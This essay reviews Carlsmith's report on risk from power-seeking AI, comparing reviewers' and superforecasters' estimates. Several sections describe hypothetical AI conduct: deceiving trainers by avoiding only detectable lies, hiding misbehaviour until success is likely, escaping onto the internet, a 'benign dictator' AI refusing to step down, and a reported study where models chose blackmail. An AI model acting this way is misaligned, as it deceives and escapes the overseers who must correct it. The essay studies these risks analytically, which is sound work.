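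He had doubts about each of the defenses. Hackers may have the advantage over defenders, and an AI system can also gain power by deceiving, threatening or trading with people. A misaligned system used to fight another is still misaligned. Its owners have to control its opportunities, but because they want to win, they have a reason to give it more resources and freedom.

Carlsmith agreed that it helps to watch where the largest computers are. But training a system takes much more computing power than running it, so a trained system might not need a large share of the world's chips to be dangerous. It might hide in many places, or a company or government might protect it. Officials might be unsure whether anything was wrong, or consider the drawbacks of intervening too great. Aschenbrenner's missiles would work well against one known system in a few known buildings, but much less well against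 thousands of systems that businesses depend on.

The comparison with China also has a weakness. Carlsmith notes that human organizations depend on human abilities, and that human values guide them in important ways. An organization made up entirely of AI systems would not have those limits. Countries can balance one another partly because people run all of them, so their success is weaker evidence about rivals that think much faster or better than any person.

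But chimpanzees are an imperfect model for humans too. They had no part in shaping human evolution, as Carlsmith acknowledges, whereas people will design AI systems, test them and decide what to connect them to. He also lists many obstacles to a takeover. A system that outperforms the best individual worker may still be weaker than a large organization with good tools. Developing new technology can require laboratories, factories and physical experiments, which are slow and hard to hide. He thought it plausible that AI systems would steal money or seize infrastructure but that people would contain them each time.

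### How systems might gain power without a conspiracy

Carlsmith had in mind many systems that may deceive people separately, without any shared plan, rather than one that persuades the whole world to trust it. Misalignment could be this widespread because, if nobody has worked out how to build aligned APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

He also expected them to take much of their power rather than wait for people to hand it over. One system might escape onto the internet and quietly make money, and another might persuade a company to do what it wants. Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that people would reverse every small seizure of power. Carlsmith thought some would instead join the many problems the world already lives with.

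AI systems may not need to deceive anyone to gain power. Carlsmith asks readers to imagine that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees don't care about helping people, but they will design vaccines, energy technology or military strategies in return for food and entertainment. Everyone knows they might seize power if they got the chance. In a pandemic, though, people would want the vaccine, and a politician who refused the chimpanzees' advice might lose to one who took it. The chimpanzees' influence would grow because they were useful, until some were in a position to take more power. Garfinkel especially liked this example.

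Carlsmith found some comfort in a world with many AI systems and gradual progress. He expected complicated bargaining between people and misaligned systems that were not yet very powerful, rather than a single AI bloc united against humanity. He also thought people should try rewarding one system for exposing another's deception. But he regarded this too as a temporary measure that would not solve the underlying problem.

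### Small warnings and survivable disasters

The reviewers use "warning shot" for events of different sizes. In Carlsmith's report, it mainly means misaligned power-seeking that people catch in fairly weak systems, perhaps inside a laboratory. Soares and Aschenbrenner were mostly discussing a disaster that people survive. An early warning can prevent a high-impact failure, but a trillion-dollar disaster comes too late for that and can only help people avoid permanent disempowerment.

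Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if AI improves gradually and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then presumably stop building systems that kept failing in the same alarming way. Carlsmith quotes this argument in his report but thinks relying on such warnings is too optimistic.

People can notice a problem without solving it. If trainers penalize a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail. They may stop making those attempts even if their goals have not changed, and people may wrongly conclude that the fault is fixed. The period of open misbehavior could be very short, because a system that understands why power is useful may soon understand why it should avoid getting caught.

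Even a well-understood danger may not stop everyone. Carlsmith's example is climate change, which is still unsolved although a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Anonymous 1 called the comparison misleading because many more actors can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build APS systems. This objection is good while only a few companies can build them. But Carlsmith expected that number to grow unless people actively prevented it, so the comparison could become more accurate.

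### Soares on the narrow target

Soares thought that most failures would be either too small to cause a trillion dollars of damage or large enough to kill everyone. He expected the usefulness of thinking to rise sharply once it reached a certain quality. For example, six-year-olds might achieve nothing in a million hours of work on a task that fourteen-year-olds could finish in the same number of hours. If AI research crossed a gap like that in a weekend, there would be no time for a large but survivable failure.

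Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking about revising his figure for Disempowerment because trillion-dollar failures and full disempowerment might be more correlated than he had assumed. He had a similar doubt about one of Aschenbrenner's hopeful scenarios, in which a frightening failure leads to a moratorium and people use the time to work on alignment with safer AI. Carlsmith replied that this would require a system dangerous enough to unite the world against a very profitable industry but still too weak to win. He thought few systems might fall in that range.

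He was less convinced that capability always arrives in sudden jumps. The first airplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took time before any could cross the Atlantic. Soares replied that getting 90% of the way to a world-saving technology would let people do many impressive things but would not save 90% of the world. That may be true of a single decisive invention, such as the microscopic machines Soares often uses as an example, but it is less persuasive for AI systems that gain power through money, hacking and political influence, since partial success in any of these can do a lot of harm.

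Carlsmith's report gives another reason to expect few survivable disasters, one that doesn't require a sudden jump. A system with good strategic judgment is less likely to try to seize power when it expects to fail. For years it may be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but choose not to, because people would respond by shutting it down. The failures people see would then come mostly from systems that misjudged their chances.

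### What people learn from disasters

Soares also expected society to waste any warning it got. He called Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics, and predicted that the world would neither stop gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, nor build and maintain the capacity to develop vaccines quickly. He thought the benefits of that research were very doubtful and described its defenders as "a mere handful of academics". By contrast, he expected AI to have huge businesses behind it and visible benefits for the public, and thought its makers could always say that a system had failed because it was too stupid.

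Carlsmith found the example of gain-of-function research fairly compelling, but he pointed to the strong reactions to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were much smaller disasters. In the report, he writes that nuclear accidents contributed to a large and perhaps harmful reduction in nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Humanity has also held back from human cloning, mostly for ethical reasons.

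Carlsmith then described an AI disaster that he thought people could not ignore. In it, a rogue system crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before governments bring it under control by turning off the entire internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He could imagine bans on research, and countries threatening to bomb any rival that built a large enough computing cluster. Soares agreed that this scenario might be enough to change people's minds, but he did not expect it to happen, because it requires such a specific level of capability.

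Aschenbrenner and Soares drew opposite lessons from the same pandemic, and both may be partly right. Regulators can quickly halt a single product that has visibly hurt someone, as they did with the vaccine. Changing a whole field of research because of a disaster that might happen next time is much harder. If a misaligned system causes harm, halting that one product may be enough to remove it, but preventing the next company from building a similar system requires changing the field.

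Nuclear power is a mixed precedent for the same reason. The accidents had an obvious cause, which made it easier for the public to demand action, and an AI disaster might also have one. But countries can replace nuclear power with coal or gas, and their neighbors' reactors don't make that choice pointless. A country that gave up APS systems would have to worry about rivals that kept them.

### One cause behind both premises

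The published summaries of the reviews by Kokotajlo, Nanda and Levinstein also briefly cover correction. Kokotajlo thought that much of other people's optimism depended on warning shots, that there were many ways suitable ones could fail to occur, and that civilization would respond badly even if they did. Nanda, who gave 63% and 64%, wanted the argument to treat warning shots as a separate question. Levinstein, who gave 80% and 50%, wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems, and to advantages that humans might have apart from intelligence. He also raised the possibility that people would voluntarily give AI systems power.

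An example with invented numbers supports Nanda's suggestion. Suppose society is equally likely to be good or bad at responding to AI problems. If it is good, the chance of a trillion-dollar failure is 30%, and the chance of then losing control is 10%. If it is bad, the failure is certain and the chance of losing control is 70%. The overall chance of a high-impact failure is 65%, the same as Carlsmith's figure.

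The disempowerment question assumes that a high-impact failure has already happened, and such failures are much more common in the society that responds badly. Given such a failure, there is a 77% chance that people are living in that society, so the chance of disempowerment is 56%. A simple average of 10% and 70% would give 40%, which is also Carlsmith's figure. Using 56% instead would raise Carlsmith's overall estimate from about 5% to about 7%. A separate question about warning shots would make the connection between failures and society's response harder to overlook.

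Garfinkel wanted to skip High-impact failures and estimate disempowerment directly, which would also avoid this problem. Carlsmith agreed with him that the trillion-dollar premise was ambiguous, and added that AI systems could leave human institutions behind without causing any "damage" in the usual sense. They might build a thriving economy of their own and settle space long before humans did. The six-premise argument excludes this case because no trillion-dollar failure comes first. Garfinkel's two answers multiply to 15%, but a direct estimate of disempowerment would also have to include such cases, so it could be somewhat higher.

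### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No misaligned AI system has yet done anything close to a trillion dollars of damage, so there is no direct evidence about how well people would recover. Recent evidence mostly concerns smaller warnings, so it is more relevant to High-impact failures than to Disempowerment.

80,000 Hours' *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power* (2025) describes a study in which the AI company Anthropic made leading models choose between failing at a task and succeeding through a harmful act such as blackmail. The models consistently chose the harmful act. Carlsmith had expected researchers to try to trigger such behavior under controlled conditions, and wrote in 2021 that such evidence "should make us sit up straight".

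The study is encouraging in one respect, because a developer looked for dangerous behavior and found it before it caused a disaster. Anonymous 1's optimism depends on this kind of early detection. But companies have continued to build and release more capable models, as Carlsmith predicted they would even after clear warnings.

Anthropic has since begun to publish its own assessments of the danger. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined the models that the company had deployed by summer 2025 and concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The company published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. If that conclusion is right, continuing to release models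 after the blackmail study was not necessarily reckless, though the conclusion doesn't cover models released after 2025.

These assessments are also slow compared with the technology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July. He thought a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but had become quite long. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could request an outside review of the report but had not done so when he wrote. A check that a company can skip is weaker than the regulation and product recalls that Carlsmith hoped serious failures would bring about.

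Those stronger measures require governments to act, and they may do so for reasons unrelated to misaligned power-seeking. Anonymous 2 suggested that people misusing AI might cause the warning shots and the reactions to them. A law that lets officials order a dangerous model off the market after criminals have exploited it could also be used against a model that misbehaves on its own. But the law would help only if someone recognized the misbehavior in time, and harm to a criminal's victims is usually easier to notice than a system waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

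## Catastrophe: whether losing control would be a disaster

The argument's final premise is that if people permanently lose power to misaligned AI systems, most of what makes the future valuable will be lost. This might be false, because the systems in charge might do something worthwhile with the world. The premise's probability depends partly on a forecast of what the systems would do and partly on an ethical judgment about what makes a future good. This ethical judgment is one reason Carlsmith later declined to defer to the superforecasters, whose median probability for the premise was 40%.

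Most reviewers expected that losing control would be a disaster. Eight gave the premise between 70% and 98%, and Soares gave 100% in his offhand figures, but Aschenbrenner gave 50%. Wallace gave no figure, but his other five answers multiply to 1.7%, close to his overall estimate of 2%, so this premise probably didn't lower that estimate much.

Even if we replace Anonymous 2's possibly misread answer with 100%, this reviewer's other answers would keep the total below 0.5%.

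### What has to be lost

For this premise, Carlsmith loosely restates Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilization could realistically take. Ord counts any new kinds of moral agents that people create as part of "humanity". AI successors could therefore carry on humanity's potential in principle, so the end of human control is not necessarily a catastrophe under this definition.

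The word "realistically" matters because an AI system that has taken over could still choose to create a wonderful future, in the sense that a person standing at a window could choose to jump out. If such unlikely choices count as open possibilities, a takeover may destroy very little potential. We could use the expected value of the future instead, but then learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought might count as a catastrophe, even though the universe had not changed. Carlsmith raises both problems but does not solve them.

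Thorstad lists three reasons someone could deny that a future without humanity would be catastrophic. Some philosophers hold that improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better. Our descendants might suffer, or the beings that replace us might be wiser and more numerous. He gave the premise a 98% probability, so he evidently put little weight on these objections.

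The first objection is also limited. Someone who sees no value in creating extra happy people may think extinction would be no loss to the distant future, but it would still kill everyone alive at the time. The objection is even weaker if humans survive a takeover and each generation lives badly under it.

### Aschenbrenner's GDP maximizer

Aschenbrenner's first reason for giving 50% is that, in most cases where AI takes over, it would be only subtly misaligned. He thought people would try very hard to stop a system with fundamentally bad goals and would probably succeed. In most takeovers, people would therefore have let the AI take over because they weren't very worried about it.

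Aschenbrenner gave the example of a system whose goal is to maximize GDP. It understands what GDP is, so it doesn't just tamper with the statistics. GDP is a fairly good measure of human welfare, so the result is fairly good too, although the system might neglect opera because it gives no weight to the intrinsic value of culture. He thought current society was already doing something like this. An AI system that only maximized GDP might even do better than current society, for example by settling space when humans would have stayed "sedentary and decadent" on Earth.

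He compared the most likely kind of takeover to a win for a political party one dislikes, such as the Liberal Democrats beating Labour. Carlsmith had often used climate change to show how people can let a disaster happen. Aschenbrenner replied that people do tolerate problems of that size, but when the Nazis threatened to take over the world, other countries stopped them.

Carlsmith rejected the first step. He expected that in most cases where humans lose power, they would badly want to keep it but be unable to. If he is right, we can infer little from a takeover about how mild the systems' faults are.

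The comparison with a political party also leaves out the word "permanently". Voters can remove a party whose policies turn out badly, and they can change their minds about how much to spend on opera. In Aschenbrenner's example, nobody could correct even a small mistake in the system's idea of welfare, so the mistake could do harm for as long as the system lasted.

### Why a small error in values might matter

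Carlsmith's other reply was that human values may be fragile. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. He wrote in his reply to Aschenbrenner that the set of values we would be happy to see a system pursue to the limit is quite small and closely tied to accidents of being human.

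GDP shows how this could happen. It usually rises along with welfare because firms mostly grow by selling people things they want. But GDP also includes investment, so an economy in which factories mainly build more factories could grow enormously while people consumed very little. It excludes a parent's care for their own child, but would include the same care if two neighbors paid each other to look after each other's children. A government that wants growth will rarely push these gaps between GDP and welfare very far, but a system with complete control and no goal except raising GDP would have every reason to.

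Carlsmith expected a power-seeking AI's goals to have nothing to do with what people ultimately care about, and thought that, with enough optimization, this alone would ruin the future. He didn't think the danger was a system with Nazi-like goals.

He was less certain about fragility than this might suggest. He told Aschenbrenner that the differences in values among humans raised important questions, which he hoped to think about more. If a small difference in values were always disastrous, it would be hard to trust any other person with the future either.

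The argument also depends on how hard the system optimizes. A system that balances many goals might never push any of them to an extreme, so the loss from its faults could be closer to losing the opera houses. But Aschenbrenner chose a system with one goal, for which fragility is most dangerous.

In the later essay, Carlsmith separates the question of what a superintelligent system would do with the world after taking over from the question of whether it would have a reason to take over. Value fragility is most directly relevant to the first question. He thinks it is irrelevant to the second when a takeover would be extremely easy, so a reader can doubt that values are fragile and still worry that humans will lose control.

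### Whether AI values could be better than ours

Aschenbrenner's second reason was that AI systems might have better values than people. He wrote that evolution is a "very naive, dumb optimization algorithm", yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so AI training might do the same. He also thought a smarter system was more likely to know what is right. Since he could not say how an AI system's situation differed from ours, he applied a "50% haircut" to the probability of catastrophe.

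This argument treats moral knowledge rather like scientific knowledge, which a more intelligent mind is better able to find. Greater intelligence would protect us only if there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone cares about, intelligent systems discover them, and the discovery changes what those systems want.

Carlsmith especially doubted the last step. His report mentions a system programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but wouldn't lead it to conclude that it should win, or reduce poverty instead. It could learn exactly what people mean by "good" and still try just as hard to lose.

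He also disagreed about what morality is. He thought the right values for us to pursue depend closely on what we in particular care about, and he did not expect misaligned systems to care about the same things. He gave the example of a system trained to maximize clicks on a website. He asked whether Aschenbrenner, if he knew that this training would not give the system something like human morality, was really neutral about whether its values or his own were more worth pursuing.

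If so, Carlsmith thought, Aschenbrenner was close to complete moral skepticism. He pointed to the philosopher Sharon Street's "Darwinian dilemma". If evolution shaped our moral beliefs, and moral truth is independent of them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if those beliefs were true. Someone who accepts this reasoning could conclude that we have no more claim to moral knowledge than the click-maximizer does. Street herself concludes that moral truth depends on our attitudes, which is much closer to Carlsmith's view.

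Carlsmith's position is stronger on the narrow point about training. Human morality developed among creatures that raised children together and needed one another's help, and a system rewarded for clicks has no such history. Aschenbrenner's hope is more plausible for a language model, which inherits more from us because it learns from human writing. But that writing includes cruelty as well as kindness, and a system can learn to describe moral reasons without acting on them.

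Even selfish agents often gain from cooperating, so very intelligent AI systems might also come to behave well by adopting cooperative habits, whatever their goals. Carlsmith took this possibility more seriously but thought it unwise to rely on it when AI systems are far more powerful than humans and no longer need anything from them. He also did not find the record of intelligent, strategic humans reassuring.

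Even if AI values turn out worse than ours, they might not be much worse, and the resulting future could fall somewhat short of what humans would have made without losing most of its value. But Carlsmith compares that future with what people could achieve with the help of aligned AI, a higher standard than present-day society.

### What humans would do with the power

Garfinkel largely agreed with Carlsmith's discussion of this premise but gave it a 75% probability. He added three considerations, all of which depend on what would happen if humans stayed in charge.

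One argument is that competition may shape future minds whatever anyone intends. If some kinds of AI system outcompete others, or communities that use them outcompete communities that don't, the winning traits may become almost inevitable, whether or not researchers solve alignment. If so, a takeover would be less bad than it seems, because much the same minds would have come to exist anyway. Carlsmith called this a helpful point.

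This argument offers little comfort, since both futures could be bad. It also works only while competition continues, as Garfinkel noted, and people who kept control might agree to limit competition. Carlsmith later gave a talk on whether good values can survive competition after people have solved alignment. In the discussion, one commenter guessed that making no effort to stop "locusts", systems that spread and consume everything they reach, would lose about 20% of the future's value. The commenter thought the loss would be no larger because defenders would probably have the advantage in space.

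Garfinkel next considered that a system could seek power and still share many human values. He imagined a benign dictator who governs well and cares about welfare and inequality, but refuses to step down. If people's values are likely to get worse over time, perhaps just through random drift, the present generation might do better by accidentally creating such a ruler than by leaving later generations in charge.

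He was unsure whether rule by a benign dictator would count as disempowerment if the typical person kept as much freedom as today. Carlsmith was inclined to say it would not, as long as humans could still direct large amounts of resources as they wished. If it does not count, the Disempowerment premise is false in this scenario, so the scenario gives no reason to lower the probability of Catastrophe.

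The most serious ethical challenge to the premise is that humans might enslave AI systems, allow far fewer of them to exist than would be ideal, or create systems whose conscious experiences are actively bad. Humans might also be so reluctant to give up power that they would lose it only by accident. Garfinkel concluded that an accidental loss of power could then be morally desirable.

Tarsney gave 80%. According to the published summary of his review, he similarly found it plausible that in many disempowerment scenarios, humans should have given the AI systems power but didn't.

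Carlsmith wrote in his report that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems may have just claims to political rights and autonomy, and that efforts to train and contain them could do serious harm. He did not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AI systems. He worried that people would lose control before they understood these questions well enough to choose wisely.

This answers Garfinkel only if people would eventually choose well. If they would go on mistreating billions of conscious systems, keeping the choice in human hands would do great harm. But AI systems that deserve better treatment might still mistreat humans and other AI systems once in charge, so the case for giving AI systems rights is much stronger than the case for being relaxed about a takeover.

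### Aschenbrenner's possible double discount

Aschenbrenner may have lowered his estimates twice to account for mild takeovers. His 20% for Disempowerment already excluded most cases of subtle misalignment. If that removed the mild takeovers, nearly all the remaining ones should be catastrophes, but he still gave Catastrophe 50%.

A simple example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose that, given the first four premises, there is a 20% chance that badly misaligned systems take over and a 20% chance that mildly misaligned ones do. Only the first outcome is a catastrophe. There are two consistent ways to answer:

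| What counts as disempowerment | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of takeover | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Only the bad kind | 20% | 100% | 20% |

Aschenbrenner's answers combine the 20% from the bottom row with the 50% from the top row, and their product is only 10%. His overall estimate comes from the following calculation:

0.25 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.50 ≈ 0.52%

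With 100% for the last step, his main estimate would double to 1.04%, and his alternative estimate, which uses Carlsmith's timelines, would rise from about 1.3% to 2.7%. With Carlsmith's 95% for that step, the main estimate would be 0.99%.

He wrote that he was "mostly" counting catastrophic cases, so the correction may be smaller. If a fifth of his 20% covered mild takeovers, Catastrophe should be 80% and the total about 0.8%.

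He may not have counted anything twice. He had proposed the 50% reduction because AI values might be better than ours, which is a different reason from subtle misalignment. He could have removed the mild cases under Disempowerment and then allowed for better values under Catastrophe. This would mean that the remaining systems were badly misaligned by human standards but still had an even chance of creating a future that was not a catastrophe. That position is coherent for someone who thinks human standards may be wrong, but it is hard to reconcile with calling those cases catastrophic.

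Aschenbrenner wrote that his views "start jibing less" with Carlsmith's framework here. He also recognized that including the subtle cases under Disempowerment would lower his probability for Catastrophe, so leaving them out should have raised it.

Correcting the whole discount would raise his estimate from about a tenth of Carlsmith's original 5% to about a fifth. He would still rank ninth of the twelve reviewers, and the panel's median would not change. Garfinkel may have made a smaller version of the same mistake, if his 75% allows for benign dictators that Carlsmith would exclude one step earlier. Even raising that 75% to 100% would only increase his total from 0.41% to 0.54%.

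## The superforecasters' estimates

The 21 superforecasters had built their records mostly by forecasting events a few months or years away. Their final median estimate of the overall risk by 2070 was 1%, compared with Carlsmith's original 5%. They gave higher probabilities than he did for the first three premises and much lower ones for the last three.

### Two rounds of forecasting

Good Judgment, the company that recruited the superforecasters, ran the project. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, explains that the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started it in 2022. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, took over the funding when FTX collapsed. It reports that its contract with Good Judgment was worth $231,000.

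In September 2022 each forecaster, working alone, answered almost the same survey as the reviewers, plus a question about whether splitting the risk into steps biases the result. Good Judgment labelled ten of them AI experts and eleven non-experts. Seventeen let Good Judgment publish their reviews, and the four who declined were all in the expert group. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the superforecasters, and others who joined them, could challenge one another and revise their answers. After a last round of updates in May 2023, it took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

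| Premise | Carlsmith | Working alone, 2022 | Final round, 2023 | Carlsmith ÷ final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | 0.7 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 8 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 25 |
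| Stated estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | 5 |

The change between the rounds is hard to interpret because new people had joined. This is clearest for Catastrophe, for which 20 of the original 21 superforecasters gave a definite number. Nine answered 95% or more, seven answered 20% or less, and only four fell in between, where the median of 76.5% lies. Six newcomers with answers of 20% or less would have lowered that median to 35%, even if nobody had revised a forecast. If the same six had given Disempowerment 4% or less, its median would have fallen from 13.5% to 4.5%, close to the final 5%. Discussion may have caused the whole change, but the published medians don't show how much came from people changing their minds and how much from newcomers.

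### Agreement up to the disaster

The product of the superforecasters' final median probabilities is about one twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's total. Their higher answers on the first three premises would have doubled his total on their own, but their answers on the last three reduced it by a factor of about fifty. The disempowerment premise accounts for a factor of eight in that reduction. If the superforecasters had given it Carlsmith's 40%, their product would have been 1.7% instead of 0.2%.

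The two sets of estimates give similar combined probabilities for the first four premises. Carlsmith's imply a 13.5% chance that misaligned AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and the superforecasters' medians imply about 10%. The superforecasters thought hard-to-align systems were more likely to exist than Carlsmith did, but less likely to do this much damage if they existed. The large disagreement is over whether people would permanently lose control after such a disaster. Carlsmith put the chance at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%.

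The superforecasters were even further from the reviewers on Disempowerment. Eleven reviewers gave a separate answer for this premise, and their median was 50%. Only Thorstad and Anonymous 2 gave less than 5%. Even Aschenbrenner, who argued in the most detail that people would regain control, gave 20%.

### Individual answers

The answers behind the medians for September 2022 varied widely and differed greatly between the two groups. The table leaves out answers that were not definite numbers, most of them from one non-expert.

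| Premise | Lowest and highest | Median of AI experts | Median of non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 5% to 91.5% | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 20% to 100% | 89.5% | 82% |
| Alignment difficulty | 5% to 100% | 65% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 0.001% to 100% | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 0% to 70% | 13.5% | 15% |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% to 100% | 20% | 96.5% |
| Stated estimate | 0% to 15% | 0.15% | 0.35% |

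The experts were more confident than the non-experts that people will be able to build APS systems and that safe ones will be much harder to make. They were also much more confident that no trillion-dollar failure would follow. The largest difference is on Catastrophe, which six of the ten experts but only one non-expert with a definite answer put at 20% or less. Knowledge of AI doesn't obviously explain this difference, because the premise is partly ethical, and reviewers who knew a great deal about AI gave it 90% or more.

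Some of the low figures may come from experts misreading the questions. One expert answered 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall, which would make sense if they had estimated each event outright and forgotten to assume that the earlier ones had happened. The experts' 20% for Catastrophe is therefore weaker evidence of a moral disagreement than it looks.

People reached their overall estimates in very different ways. One expert gave 100% for both Incentives and Alignment difficulty but 0.001% for High-impact failures, and so was almost certain that the problem would not cause great damage by 2070. One non-expert gave 100% for both Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures and 20% for Disempowerment, with an overall estimate of 12%. Only three of the 18 definite overall estimates were above Carlsmith's 5%. The highest was 15%, half of Lifland's figure.

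One expert submitted two complete sets of forecasts, one for each of two meanings of "strategic awareness", a term that Thorstad and Lifland had also found unclear. Carlsmith averaged the two sets in the public spreadsheet because they were distorting the median. He also replaced several entries of 0.01% from one non-expert because he thought the person's written review supported only vaguer answers such as "less than 0.5%".

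A later project helps explain such doubts. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, brought together people worried about AI and a group of skeptics, most of them superforecasters. Each side considered which future findings would change its estimate the most. The worried group's top questions were about alignment and alignment research, while the skeptics' were about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

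Good Judgment's medians show that its forecasters mostly accepted that alignment is hard, so an argument that it is even harder would have little effect on their overall estimates. To raise those estimates much, they would need a reason to think that a badly aligned system would try to overpower everyone and could succeed.

### The questions about AGI

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. Their final median probabilities were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% probability that humans losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200.

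These questions closely follow ones that the Future Fund had published for its essay contest. Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* describes a world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less, and whole companies run without people. AGI counts as developed once AI systems bring about an equally profound transformation, economic or otherwise.

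The superforecasters gave a 40% probability to AGI by 2070 and 80% to APS systems by the same date. It makes sense that the APS estimate is higher, because APS systems need only be feasible and excel at some tasks, while AGI has to exist and cover the whole economy. Carlsmith accepted that the two figures are technically compatible but was not sure the definitions differ enough to explain such a large gap.

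If every world with AGI also has feasible APS systems, the two answers imply that AI still can't do most people's jobs in half of the worlds where APS systems are feasible by 2070. A forecaster who believes this probably has fairly modest systems in mind when answering the later premises. The 5% on Disempowerment would then partly reflect systems weaker than the ones Carlsmith was worried about. The 80% on Timelines would also not show that the superforecasters expected his kind of system sooner than he did.

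Their other answers support this reading. Dividing the stated 1% by the 80% for Timelines gives a risk of 1.25% if APS systems are feasible by 2070. Their estimate of the risk given AGI by 2070 was 6%, nearly five times as high. Some of the difference comes from the deadlines, since a system built in 2065 would have five years to cause a catastrophe under the six premises and 135 years under the AGI question. The AGI question also doesn't require a trillion-dollar failure to come first.

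Carlsmith's original figures imply a risk of 7.9% if the Timelines premise is granted. The superforecasters came fairly close to this when the question specified very capable AI and allowed much more time, though Carlsmith would presumably have given a higher figure for 2200. The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration similarly found that its two groups disagreed less about the risk from AI over longer periods.

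Beckstead's answer to nearly the same question was 15%. He had offered $500,000 for published work that persuaded the fund to lower that figure to 7% or raise it to 35%. The superforecasters' median was already below 7%. He was closer to them on when AGI would arrive, giving a 20% chance by 2043 and 60% by 2100. He found Carlsmith's premise probabilities reasonable but thought the overall probability was perhaps a little low.

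### Why Carlsmith changed his estimate only slightly

By the time the results came out in October 2023, Carlsmith's own estimate was above 10%. He wrote that he had moved somewhat toward the superforecasters, but not heavily. The arguments in their written reviews had not persuaded him much. He was unsure how far to trust their probabilities alone on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

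Carlsmith accepted that the superforecasters' lower figures should reduce his own estimate a little. If higher figures would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him less worried, by an amount that depends on what he expected. In an invented example, his estimate starts at 10%, he thinks there is an 80% chance that the superforecasters' estimate will be lower than his, and any other result would raise his estimate to 15%. The lower result should then reduce his estimate to 8.75%, because 0.8 × 8.75 + 0.2 × 15 = 10. If he had considered the two results equally likely, the lower result should reduce his estimate to 5%. Carlsmith made no forecast beforehand, but he thought he would have expected the lower figures, which supports a small change.

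Carlsmith's first reason is weaker than it seems, as he partly conceded. Two people can agree on all the considerations and still weigh them differently. Good forecasters may be better at this weighing, which is hard to explain in a review, so an unpersuasive written argument is poor evidence that the forecaster's estimate is wrong. Carlsmith compared the problem to his disagreement with financial markets and academic economists, whose expectations of explosive growth from AI also seemed lower than his. He said such outside evidence had made him somewhat more skeptical of his own view.

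### The superforecasters' record on AI

The case for deferring to superforecasters rests on their record, and another project has tested part of it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought superforecasters together with experts on various threats to humanity. The 169 participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 2.1%, while the experts' was 12%.

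The blogger Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, asked in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* whether results like these should make people less worried. He thought such tournaments seemed trustworthy, but found it strange that the experts and superforecasters were so far apart. One participant, commenting under Carlsmith's post, disputed that there had been much debate, saying that their group barely argued and that most superforecasters had not engaged with the arguments in depth. That complaint applies less to Good Judgment's project, whose forecasters answered a long questionnaire about a single report.

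By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares each group's probabilities with what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
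| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But the four results are not independent, because someone who underestimated how fast language models were improving would have been wrong about all of them. This is closer to one large error than to four. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate.

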